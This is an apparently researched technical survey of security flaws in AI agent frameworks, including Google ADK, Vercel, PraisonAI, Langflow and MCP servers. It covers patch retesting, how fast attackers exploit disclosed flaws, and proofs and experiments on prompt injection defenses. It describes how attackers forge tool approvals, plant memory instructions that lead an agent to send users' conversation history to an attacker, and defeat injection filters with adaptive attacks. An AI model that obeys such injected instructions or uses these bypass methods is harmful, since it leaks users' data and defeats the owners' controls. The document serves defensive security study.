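The weakness in Google's ADK was in how it handled human approval. A developer can mark a tool as sensitive, and ADK then pauses and asks a person to confirm the call. OSV's *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* reports that when a confirmation arrived, ADK didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the details matched the agent's original call. An attacker able to insert events into the session's history could therefore supply an approval for a call that nobody had been asked to confirm.

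Google fixed this in ADK for Python 2.5.0, released on July 16, and the CVE followed on July 29, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026). Companies keep a log of approvals to show that a person authorized each sensitive action. But as trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out, a log from before the fix can't by itself prove that the framework carried out the action the person saw.

Vercel's flaw was in two add-on packages that let its AI SDK run coding agents in a sandbox. Code inside the sandbox could request tools on the host through a relay that was meant to serve only an approved helper program. The relay identified the helper by looking for its file path in the requesting process's command line, so any other program with that path in its command line could pass this check. To exploit this, an attacker needed to already have code running in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session that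 offered host tools. Vercel released fixes on July 10.

trackr.live treats all of these as one missing check, which is right for Amazon and Google but a stretch for Vercel. Amazon's and Google's software accepted a record of a past decision without asking who had written the record. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had done much the same with saved state. Vercel's relay identified a program by a detail that other programs could copy, which is closer to OpenClaw's chat adapters accepting a display name as proof of identity. Developers have known for a long time how to authenticate a local program, so a patch to the relay is enough.

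Because no model was involved, any filter or safety training attached to it had no effect, and a company that relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests had no protection left. But such a company was already vulnerable, since an authenticated caller could have tried to persuade the model to make the same call. AWS also tells customers in its documentation that anyone who passes authentication can reach the harness's tools. The approval flaw at Google seems worse, because developers have good reason to rely on approval as a control.

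One repair is to have the framework issue its own identifier when the model returns a tool call, store it where callers can't write, and refuse to execute any call without a matching identifier. That would restore the guarantee that every executed call came from the model, but it wouldn't show that anyone legitimate wanted the call. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) got models to repeat attacker-written text formatted as a tool call, which the surrounding software then executed. The attack worked in six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, ADK 2.0 and Microsoft Agent Framework. A check on the call's origin would have passed because the model had produced it.

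### Repairs that vendors leave to developers

The fix to Amazon's harness did not change Strands, the open-source kit underneath it. In the Python version of Strands, a tool call at the end of the message history still runs without a new call to the model. This has a legitimate use, because it lets an agent that stopped halfway continue. Strands Agents documents the history as trusted input and tells developers not to fill it from any source a caller can influence.

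The same behavior was a vulnerability in the hosted product and a documented rule in the library. The difference is partly justified, because Amazon operates the harness and knows that its messages come from outside callers. The library can't detect whether an application built the history itself or copied it from a web request, although a developer who writes an application with Strands does know.

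But the rule is easy to get wrong, and every team that must accept history from callers has to implement it. The developer is supposed to strip tool calls from the end of the history. Since Strands looks only at the last message, removing one tool call may expose another just before it, so the developer has to keep stripping until the history no longer ends with one. Strands could instead make continuation a separate operation that applications must request explicitly. That would change a shared component and break some existing programs.

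Microsoft takes a similar position on Agent Framework. In its documentation, it describes security as a shared responsibility and leaves developers to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools appropriately. Developers have to provide some checks themselves, because only they know which folder an agent should work in or which customers may see which records.

Ananto and colleagues provide some evidence on how well developers handle this responsibility. They tested open-source MCP servers written by many separate developers. Each server describes its tools to the model, for instance by stating that an argument is a file within the workspace. The researchers treated these descriptions as guarantees and checked whether the code matched them.

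Their program first has a language model (GPT-4.1) match each argument to suitable checks from a list of 74, so that a file path gets different checks from a web address. It then calls each tool for 60 seconds with many automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and monitors which files, network addresses and programs the tool uses. The monitoring is needed because ordinary fuzzing only looks for crashes, and a tool can read a forbidden file and return its contents without crashing.

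The researchers could run 273 servers properly. The program flagged 508 possible bugs. They rejected 103 after manual review and merged another 152 as duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs were in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

| Kind of bug | Bugs | What the tool does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns hostile text without making it harmless |
| Path traversal | 64 | Uses files outside the permitted folder |
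| Log injection | 58 | Lets input forge or alter log entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sends out data it should keep |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of the input as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to delete a file after use |

About two thirds of the bugs involve reflected output or log injection. These usually cause harm only if another program displays the output as a web page or someone relies on the log. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying, because an agent that reads a stranger's document can pass a file path the stranger chose. Only three bugs let input run as a command.

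The 43% applies only to the servers the researchers could test, not to all MCP servers. They started with 1,404 Python or JavaScript repositories that had at least ten GitHub stars and offered at least one tool. Most dropped out because they would not install, or needed a password or an outside service to run, so servers that hold credentials for someone's mailbox are largely missing. Some of the checks also depend on the language model's judgment of what a tool should refuse, and a developer might reasonably say they never promised that the tool would refuse it.

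Other methods would have found other bugs. When Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the same tools, it flagged 119 servers, nearly the same number as their own program, but only 71 servers were flagged by both.

Still, a large share of fairly popular servers did not enforce limits implied by their own descriptions. It seems unwise for a framework's safety to depend on thousands of developers each remembering to check a path. Most of the checks in the table don't depend on what a tool is for, so the kits that developers use to build MCP servers could include them. For example, a kit could offer a ready-made type for "a file in this folder" that rejects anything outside it. Developers would still have to name the folder, but not write the check.

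### Outside the policy, or working as designed

Some vendors reply that a reported problem isn't a vulnerability. LlamaIndex's security policy excludes prompt injection, and OpenClaw's excludes it when the attack bypasses no other control. Vendors have an interest in defining vulnerabilities narrowly, but outside researchers sometimes exclude the same problems.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, attacked an agent built on Amazon Bedrock through a web page. The page's text influenced the summary the agent wrote at the end of the session and saved as a memory. In later conversations, the planted instructions told the agent to send the user's conversation history to the attacker. The researchers said this was not a vulnerability in Bedrock and blamed the general problem of prompt injection.

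That seems too generous. The damage lasted because the memory feature placed a summary of untrusted text among the agent's standing instructions, where the model was likely to follow it. Keeping such summaries apart from instructions, or limiting what an agent can send after reading one, would change the platform's design. A policy that excludes all prompt injection makes people less likely to consider such changes.

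An attack on agents built with Google's ADK also relied on trust between components. According to Aviatrix, a network security company, the attacker put malicious text in a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). An agent with few privileges read the text and then triggered commands that a more privileged agent ran in the automated system that builds and tests the software. Restricting the first agent achieved little, because the second acted on its messages. To fix this, the privileged agent has to either ignore instructions from an agent that reads untrusted text or accept only a few fixed requests from it.

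When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the agent's software starts it by running a command from the software's settings. In 2026, OX Security, a security firm, argued that this was a flaw in the design of MCP, because any application that lets an outsider influence the settings also lets the outsider run programs. Anthropic, which created MCP, agreed that MCP works this way but regarded the behavior as intended and held that applications must control which commands they pass on.

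Anthropic is right that software can't start a local server without running a program. A filter in the protocol also couldn't reliably separate good commands from bad ones, judging by how such filters have performed elsewhere. But an application can solve the problem itself. After the AutoJack attack on AutoGen Studio, the maintainers stopped taking the program's details from the incoming connection, which closed that route of attack without changing MCP.

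But OX has a good point that the repair should go in the standard MCP kits. If many applications pass on commands from untrusted sources, reminding their developers to be careful isn't enough. The kits could start only programs that the computer's owner has already registered. This would require a new shared component and annoy people who add servers automatically, and it wouldn't protect applications that start servers with their own code. It still looks more promising than waiting to fix each application until it has an incident.

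### Flaws that don't fit in a CVE

A CVE works best for a flaw in one program that is fixed in a later version. The CVE for the LangGraph loader, for example, lists the product and a fixed version, so a company can search its servers for anything older than 1.0.10 and upgrade it. Scanners automate this search, usually by relying on identifiers and version numbers.

The idea of an affected version fits a managed service less well. For Amazon's harness, the affected version is the service as it was before July 31, 2026. Customers can't look up a version number or compare the old code with the new. trackr.live suggests that they send a harmless test request and keep the rejection as evidence, which is sensible, although few customers will do it.

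Strands' developers consider it correct to run a tool call from the end of its history, so the behavior has no CVE and no patched release. An application that copies callers' messages into Strands may have the same weakness that Amazon repaired in its own service. A scanner that looks up version numbers won't report it, because the flaw comes from combining a library that trusts its history with an application that doesn't protect that history, and neither has a faulty version by itself.

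Rating flaws one at a time can also hide how they combine into an attack, as it could have in OpenClaw's gateway. LangGraph's query flaw and loader flaw have separate CVEs. According to the loader flaw's advisory, only an attacker who already has some access can use it. That is true of the loader flaw alone, but the query flaw provided that access.

The number of CVEs isn't a good guide to the number of mistakes. Vercel's relay has two identifiers because the same error was in two packages. Google's single identifier accompanied a release that closed two separate attack routes. One was the forged approval. In the other, when ADK resumed a session, it accepted a tool call contained in a user's own message.

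The main difficulty with a protocol is that there may be no corrected version. Many applications can follow MCP's rules for starting local servers, and some will expose the feature to outsiders. Each of those applications can have its own CVE and patch, but the rules they all followed have neither, so the flaws will appear in the CVE catalogue as unrelated bugs by different developers.

The decision to issue a CVE often belongs to the vendor. Google assigned the CVE for ADK's forged approvals, as large companies commonly do for their own products. Microsoft issued none for the saved-state flaw in Agent Framework, saying the software was not yet generally available when Check Point reported the flaw, but it strengthened the framework and paid the researchers $10,000. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, which draws on reporting by The Register, Google first disputed another Check Point finding,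 about an ADK development component that could write files. Google later changed the software and paid $3,133.70, but that flaw also had no CVE as of August 6.

The same article mentions attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan on coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Malicious text on GitHub could make each assistant reveal secrets in its output. All three companies paid a reward, which suggests they took the reports seriously, but by April none of the three findings had a CVE or a public advisory. Someone comparing these products by their CVE counts would therefore have missed a weakness they all shared.

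Severity scores depend on assumptions about how people will use the software. Google's flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, partly because Google assumed that an attacker would need no privileges. Whether this is true depends on how the developer has protected the session history. For a framework, the score is closer to the flaw's severity in the worst reasonable application than in a typical one.

For libraries, the CVE system has the opposite problem: it lists too many vulnerabilities. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the outside libraries of five agent programs: Goose, OpenCode, Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI and DeepSeek Harness. A standard scanner matched these libraries to 303 different CVEs. The researchers wanted to know how many of these could affect an agent in use.

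They narrowed the list to 25 cases in which the agent's normal functions could reach the vulnerable code. For each case, they wrote a task based on the program's documentation and ran it three times with the vulnerable library and three times with the fixed one, keeping everything else the same. Their analysis program, OSCAR, compared the runs. A difference counted only if it matched what the patch was supposed to change. On a separate set of 50 known cases, OSCAR had classified 48 correctly.

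In nine of the 25 cases, the flaw had a real effect, which the researchers confirmed by reading the full records of the runs. In the other 16, OSCAR found no effect or the evidence was inconclusive. Ji and colleagues built each task to meet the conditions for the flaw, so the nine cases show that such flaws can have real effects but don't measure how often they do. The other CVEs could still cause harm, since different tasks might trigger them.

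The nine cases involve only five different CVEs. One in Requests, a widely used Python library for web requests, turned up in three of the programs. In the OpenCode test, the agent had to fetch and summarize a support ticket. The old version of Requests picked up a saved login from a file on the machine and sent it to the wrong server. The login then came back in the tool's result, and OpenCode included it in the next request to the model. In an ordinary program, only the wrong server would have received the login. Here the model's provider received it too, and it became part of the conversation, where a later prompt injection might extract it.

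In five of the nine cases, the effect reached the model in this way. The other four changed files outside the intended folder but left no trace in the tool's result, so neither the model nor a person reading the conversation would have noticed. Three of those four came from one flaw in a tool for controlling phones, which saved screenshots to whatever path the task's settings specified. The fixed version rejects any path outside the folder, and upgrading to it fixes all three agents.

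## Retests after patching: incomplete fixes and the race with attackers

Developers often check a patch by repeating the attack from the original report. If the attack no longer works, the advisory lists the new version as fixed. But this tests only one way of reaching the faulty behavior, while a security invariant has to hold on every execution path. For example, if an agent must never write outside one folder, blocking the file path in the report doesn't protect a second tool that writes files with its own code. A failed attack can also mislead if the tester's copy of the software was broken and would have refused anything.

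### A retest with a control

In *Beyond the Patch*, independent researcher Garware (2026) describes a small method that deals with both problems. For each flaw, Garware read the advisory, found the code change that fixed the flaw, and installed the versions from before and after the change in separate environments. Garware then searched the source code for other ways to break the same invariant.

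Garware tested each version with a harmless probe, an action that succeeds only if the invariant is broken. For a file tool, the probe might try to read a marker file placed outside the permitted folder. Other probes loaded inert code that left a marker behind, or checked whether an expression could reach Python's import function, without calling it.

Each probe came with a positive control, a permitted action that had to succeed at the same point in the program. For the file tool, this could be reading a file inside the folder. Without a control, a tool that crashed on every request would look secure.

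A retest has three possible results. If the control fails, the result is "inconclusive", whatever the probe did. If the control succeeds, the result is "violation" when the probe has its forbidden effect and "no violation observed" when it doesn't. "No violation observed" applies only to the probe, version and configuration tested.

The rule for inconclusive results seems stricter than necessary. If a tool reads a file outside its folder, that is evidence of a flaw whether or not the control worked, and Garware accepts that the rule can hide a real violation. But the rule prevents the more dangerous mistake of calling broken software fixed. Garware also ran the test program in fourteen situations, twelve of them with deliberate faults such as a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run, and the program gave the expected verdict each time.

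### Four rounds of repairs to one tool loader

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, could load tools from a code file in its working folder, and loading the file ran its code. This is safe only if nobody but the owner can influence the folder's contents. The fix for CVE-2026-40287 made the loader ignore the file unless the owner had turned on a setting.

Another PraisonAI function, used with templates, loaded tools with its own code. Garware tested both paths with the setting off.

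| PraisonAI version | Path in the original report | Template path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Anyone who repeated only the original attack would have concluded that version 4.6.31 was fixed. As a control, Garware turned the setting on. Both paths then loaded the file, which showed that the probes were reaching the right code.

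Garware was reconstructing a known case. The template path already had its own identifier, and OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) records that the earlier fix guarded two files and missed a third. The test shows that the method would have caught this omission, but not how often it would find unknown ones.

The advisories also list 4.5.139 as the version that fixed the first path, but Garware examined the published packages and found the guard only in 4.5.140 and later. An owner who installed exactly the recommended version had no protection on either path.

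Version 4.6.32 was also vulnerable, although both entries in the table's last row are accurate. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists repairs to tool loading in versions 4.5.128, 4.5.139 and 4.6.32, then two more unguarded places that the developers fixed in 4.6.40. Garware mentions this last gap but calls it unpatched, which was out of date by November. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes the change in 4.6.32 as a "chokepoint refactor", which suggests that the developers were trying to send every load through one check, but two functions that ran code named in a configuration file still did their own loading.

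The developers' approach was sound, and they could enforce it with an automated test that rejects new code that loads files without the check. Without such a test, they depend on someone remembering every caller, much as OpenClaw's developers did when they fixed three bypasses of one command allowlist in three days.

### Five other repairs

Garware ran the same kind of test on five flaws in three other frameworks. Every control succeeded.

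| Part tested | What should be impossible | Violation in | No violation observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid file tools | Reading or writing outside the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid expression evaluator | Reaching Python's dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid tool dispatch | Starting a tool without an authorized sender | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno Python tools | Reading outside the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
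| CrewAI file writer | Writing outside the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

In Langroid's dispatch flaw, as in the one in Amazon's harness, the framework ran a tool call that came from a user instead of the model. Garware also tested this flaw and the expression evaluator by sending a message through Langroid's normal processing, and got the same results, which confirms that outside input could reach the faulty code. The table lists Langroid 0.65.2 as both fixed and vulnerable because "fixed" refers to one flaw, though people easily read it as describing the whole release.

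The official CVE record for the CrewAI flaw links to a code change but lists no fixed version. Third-party databases had listed every version after 1.10.2rc1 as safe, but this was an inference, and the file writer in the later version 1.11.0 could still write outside the target folder. A company whose scanner relied on those databases would have had no warning about 1.11.0. Garware found that 1.11.1 includes the missing check but didn't test every prerelease in between, so an earlier version may also include it.

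We can't estimate from these tests how many patches for agent frameworks are incomplete. Garware hand-picked recent flaws that were easy to test offline, and PraisonAI was the only case in which a patched flaw survived on another path. The other five probes varied the input but stayed on the path in the original report, so they didn't check for others. In the PraisonAI test, Garware called the loading functions directly rather than attacking a running server. Garware had also reported one of the Langroid flaws, and nobody else has repeated the tests.

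*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at NIST, cites earlier work on ordinary software in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. The share could well be higher for agent frameworks, because many have several routes to the same tool, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Two flaws in Langflow

Langflow lets people build agents and workflows by connecting components on a screen. Each component contains Python code, which the server runs. In April 2025, *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) disclosed CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that let anyone take over a Langflow server without logging in. A function meant to check code also ran it. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

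In March 2026, Langflow's developers published an advisory for a second flaw, CVE-2026-33017. Owners can make a workflow public, so that anyone with the link can use it without an account. The function that ran public workflows also let visitors supply a replacement workflow, including its code. The developers had built the replacement feature for logged-in users to test unsaved changes.

Whether the two flaws share a root cause depends on how one defines the term. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) calls them distinct. The person who found the second flaw describes it on HackerNoon as "Same root cause pattern. Different endpoint. Different fix."

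The coding mistakes were different. One function lacked a login check, and the other accepted input it didn't need. Adding a login check couldn't fix the second because public workflows are supposed to work without a login. The finder's fix was to make public workflows run only the version saved on the server.

But both flaws let strangers run their own code on the server by getting it to a Python function that executes text as a program, with no sandbox around it. I would call this one design weakness exposed by two bugs.

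A sandbox around that function would have limited the damage from both flaws, and would also limit the damage from any undiscovered route to it.

The person who found the second flaw studied the first patch, then searched for the same pattern in places the developers hadn't checked. Attackers can do this too, so an incomplete patch can lead them to the flaws it leaves unfixed.

The second repair was also missing from the release that was supposed to contain it. Langflow stated in its release notes that version 1.8.2 included the fix, and both the NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Users asked for a ready-made container image of it so that they could upgrade. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), two researchers at the security firm JFrog, report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that they couldn't find the patch in the 1.8.2 code. They ran the published attack against that version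 and took control of the server. The fix was in version 1.9.0, which hadn't come out yet, although a development build containing it did stop the attack.

Repeating the original attack is a weak test of a patch, but here it would have been enough to show that 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. It seems nobody who listed that version as safe had tried it. The maintainers corrected their advisory quickly after hearing from JFrog, but other databases took longer. In mid-May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no available solution, whereas the NVD now gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

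### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow before an official release fixed it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports attacks within 20 hours of the March 17 advisory. According to SC Media, Sysdig first saw them on its own decoy systems, where four addresses sent identical attacks within minutes of one another. Attacks on decoys harm no real owner, but on March 25 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. JFrog confirmed the next day that owners still had no official fixed release to install.

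The 20-hour count should also have started earlier. A description of the same weakness by the security company depthfirst (2026) is dated February 10, five weeks before the advisory. On March 10, Langflow's developers merged their fix into the public code, where anyone could read it.

The best-known example of attackers' speed involves a different PraisonAI flaw, CVE-2026-44338. An old server component came with authentication turned off, so anyone who could reach it could list the owner's agents or start the owner's workflow. The developers had left it to owners to protect the server. Sysdig's first-hand report, *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), puts the advisory at 13:56 UTC on May 11 and the first request aimed at the flaw at 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later.

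That request came from an automated scanner, which asked for the list of agents and did not try to start a workflow. Clark interprets this as a check to identify vulnerable machines for later use. The scanner did take advantage of the missing authentication, but Clark doesn't report that anyone ran an agent, stole a credential or harmed an owner. The article's title and text use the term "rapid exploitation", which overstates a request that only read a list. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks.

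An attacker who started a workflow could not have given it instructions, because the server ignored the message in the request. The harm would have depended on what the owner had built the workflow to do, but the attacker could at least have run up the owner's bill with a model provider. The owner might not have been able to detect the attack from the server's logs, because a stranger's successful request looked the same as a legitimate one.

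Version 4.6.34 fixed the missing authentication. Owners who hurried to install it still had the two unguarded tool-loading functions, which stayed open until 4.6.40.

### Whether the race has become faster

These cases suggest that owners now have hours to install a patch. Lbath and colleagues tested that idea on a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in how long vendors took to fix flaws or how soon attacks followed. They did find that new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

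Lbath and colleagues measured the time to fix using 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 cases.

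This median leaves out reports that vendors never fixed. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that finders sent in large batches, compared with 58 to 94% in programs that selected their reports more carefully. The batches also differed in quality and age, so sending reports in bulk may not be the cause of the lower fix rates. Still, many agent frameworks depend on small teams of maintainers, who are likely to struggle with a large number of reports sooner than a large vendor would.

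The researchers measured the time to attack as the time between a flaw's CVE record appearing and CISA listing the flaw. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the median was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day the record appeared. Fast attacks were therefore already common before AI systems were finding many vulnerabilities.

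The unchanged median doesn't really contradict Sysdig, because CISA can list a flaw well after attacks begin. It listed the Langflow flaw eight days after the advisory, although the decoys had recorded attacks within one day. If attackers had cut their time from three days to three hours, the listing dates might hardly have moved. Decoys, by contrast, record every low-effort scan and can't show how many real systems attackers go on to compromise.

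Langflow's timeline suggests that a small project can lose time between merging a repair and releasing it. The finder reported the flaw on February 25, and the developers merged a repair 13 days later, far faster than the Zero Day Initiative's median. More than two weeks after that, they still had not released a version that included the repair.

### Working backwards from a fix

The changes in a patch point to the flaw it repairs. With open-source software, attackers can often see those changes before a fixed release is available to most users. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks. If he is right, keeping an advisory secret until the release is ready protects users less than it used to.

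There is good evidence that models can use public patches to write attacks. Lbath and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did this for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

There is much less evidence that attackers are doing it at scale. Public attack code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. The researchers can't tell whether defenders have kept up, attackers have yet to use these models widely, or the catalogues are missing what attackers do.

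Relying on attackers to stay slow is unwise when the means to move faster are freely available. Even without better code, maintainers can reduce the risk by preparing a fix privately and then publishing the code change, the release and the advisory together. Langflow published its code change first, its advisory a week later and its release last.

### AI tools that write the repair

If AI can help attackers read patches, it might also help developers write them. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, using two groups of flaws in AI software. The first group contained 41 flaws that could be attacked only by involving a language model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database query. The second contained 75 ordinary flaws, such as a file path that leads outside its folder.

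The researchers tested 20 pairs, combining each of five repair tools with each of four models. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built, blocked several variants of the attack and passed tests of its normal functions. To test every repair against the same attack, the researchers replayed fixed examples of malicious model output instead of running a live model.

On average, the pairs repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model, 10.8 percentage points less than for ordinary flaws in AI software. Ma and colleagues also report a 15.5-point gap with conventional software. That comparison is weaker because it appears to rest on published scores for only seven of the pairs, and six of those scores come from a benchmark of general programming problems rather than security flaws.

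Results also varied widely between pairs of tool and model. The best pair, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired flaws involving a model almost as often (22 of 41, or 54%) as ordinary ones (42 of 75, or 56%). Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the gap may have shrunk.

The most common failed repair kept the software working but left part of the attack open. In one case, a model's output could put harmful web code on a user's screen. The AI tool's patch cleaned output on the usual path, but messages that were already formatted took another path and skipped the cleaning. The human developers' patch cleaned everything at the last step before display, which covered both paths.

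In another case, a model could write a database query that created files on the server. The AI tool blocked queries that contained certain words, even if the queries were harmless. The developers had configured the database itself to block the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

People had made the same two mistakes in PraisonAI's tool loader and OpenClaw's command filter. AI tools will probably write patches faster than people do, but a patch in the wrong place will still need a second one. Correct repairs for flaws involving a model were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for ordinary flaws, though both kinds of repair typically changed a single file.

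### Installations that stay out of date

Even a complete patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so one would expect organizations to treat them as urgent. Older research on company computers found that a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

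Automatic updates help only somewhat. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them, compared with 41 days for manual updates. An agent framework is often a library inside another company's application, in which case users have to wait for the application's developers to adopt the new version and release their own update. Tools can automatically propose the new version to developers. In one study, projects accepted 65% of the security updates proposed this way, and only 3% of the updates broke the software.

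Updating may not change settings that an owner has already copied. PraisonAI's sample configuration opened the server to the network with authentication off, and Clark advises owners to upgrade and to check every installation that started from it.

Lbath and colleagues recommend dividing systems waiting for a patch into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one part gains less. They rate the evidence for this as moderate. It comes mainly from Chrome, where reports of one kind of attack fell from nine to two in six months after Google began isolating websites from one another.

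## Experiments on prompt injection: what model training and filters achieve

Patches change the code around the model, but not how the model responds to malicious instructions in the text it reads, such as an invoice. Developers mostly address this by training the model to ignore injected instructions and by adding filters to detect them. Both help, but how much depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

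### Why the database repair doesn't carry over

In SQL injection, text typed into a web form becomes part of a command in SQL, the usual language for databases. Parameterized queries fix this completely. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or search for, whatever it contains.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns against expecting a similar repair for prompt injection. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. The model reads the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, so a sentence hidden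 in the CV can work as an instruction. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give it less authority, which makes an attack harder but doesn't create the boundary between instructions and data that a database has.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Developers should therefore make attacks less likely and limit the damage they can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

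Parameterized queries still work inside an agent, but they protect less there. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built a mock university records system in which every database tool used parameterized queries. They point out that an injected instruction could still change the values in a query. For example, the agent might request a different student's record, and the database would process this as a normal request.

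Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. David C says a decade of breaches led to the better defaults that have made these attacks rare today.

### Proofs of impossibility and their assumptions

David C's view is a prediction based on how current models work. Other researchers have tried to prove that complete protection is impossible.

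Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that, like current language models, convert trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal numbers and process them together. They argue that in a secure agent, important decisions such as whether to call a tool should depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded or whether meaningless characters have been added. Their theorem is that nothing inside such a model can guarantee this.

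Part of the proof concerns provenance. Suppose someone looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are. It is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, so the guess can be perfect only if there is no overlap. The rest of the proof relies on two further points. Untrusted text feeds into the calculation that produces tool calls, and training covers a finite number of examples, while there are endless ways to disguise a sentence.

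The overlap is easy to show for single words, because the model starts with the same numbers for "send" whether the owner or the plumber wrote it. Deeper in the model, a word's representation also reflects its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the groups overlap there too. This is plausible, but if the overlap were small, the best guess would rarely be wrong. With a TV of 0.98, it would be wrong only 1% of the time.

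*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no such program can leave all safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every prompt safe all at once. A program that meets the first two conditions changes nothing in a series of safe prompts that approach the line between safe and unsafe. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it also leaves unchanged the prompt at the end of the series, which lies exactly on the line. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond that point, some clearly unsafe prompts get through too.

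This result doesn't apply to an ordinary filter because it makes sudden jumps, letting one prompt through and blocking another that is nearly the same. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover such filters, output checks, better training or changes to the model itself.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that block prompts. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that can be locked quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open. The researchers construct a model that opens such puzzles and obeys the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle in time, or even distinguish it from a harmless prompt. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and the researchers accept that their model is contrived. But real filters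 are often much smaller than the models they protect, so a model may understand a disguised instruction that its filter can't.

The same researchers prove a limit on filters that check the model's output, but only for cases where it is hard to tell whether an output is harmful. Many of an agent's actions are easier to judge. For example, a program can check whether an email is going to an address the owner has approved without analyzing why the agent is sending it.

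None of these proofs predicts how often attacks will succeed in practice.

### Published defenses against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a new defense against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defense and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against such attackers. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

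The researchers used automated methods that try an attack, score the result and improve the next attempt. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Two of the twelve defenses were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, and both failed at least 96% of the time. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on the other ten.

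| What the defense does | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model to resist injections | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Trains the model to resist injections | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
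| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. OpenClaw's markers around outside content are the same general kind of defense as Spotlighting.

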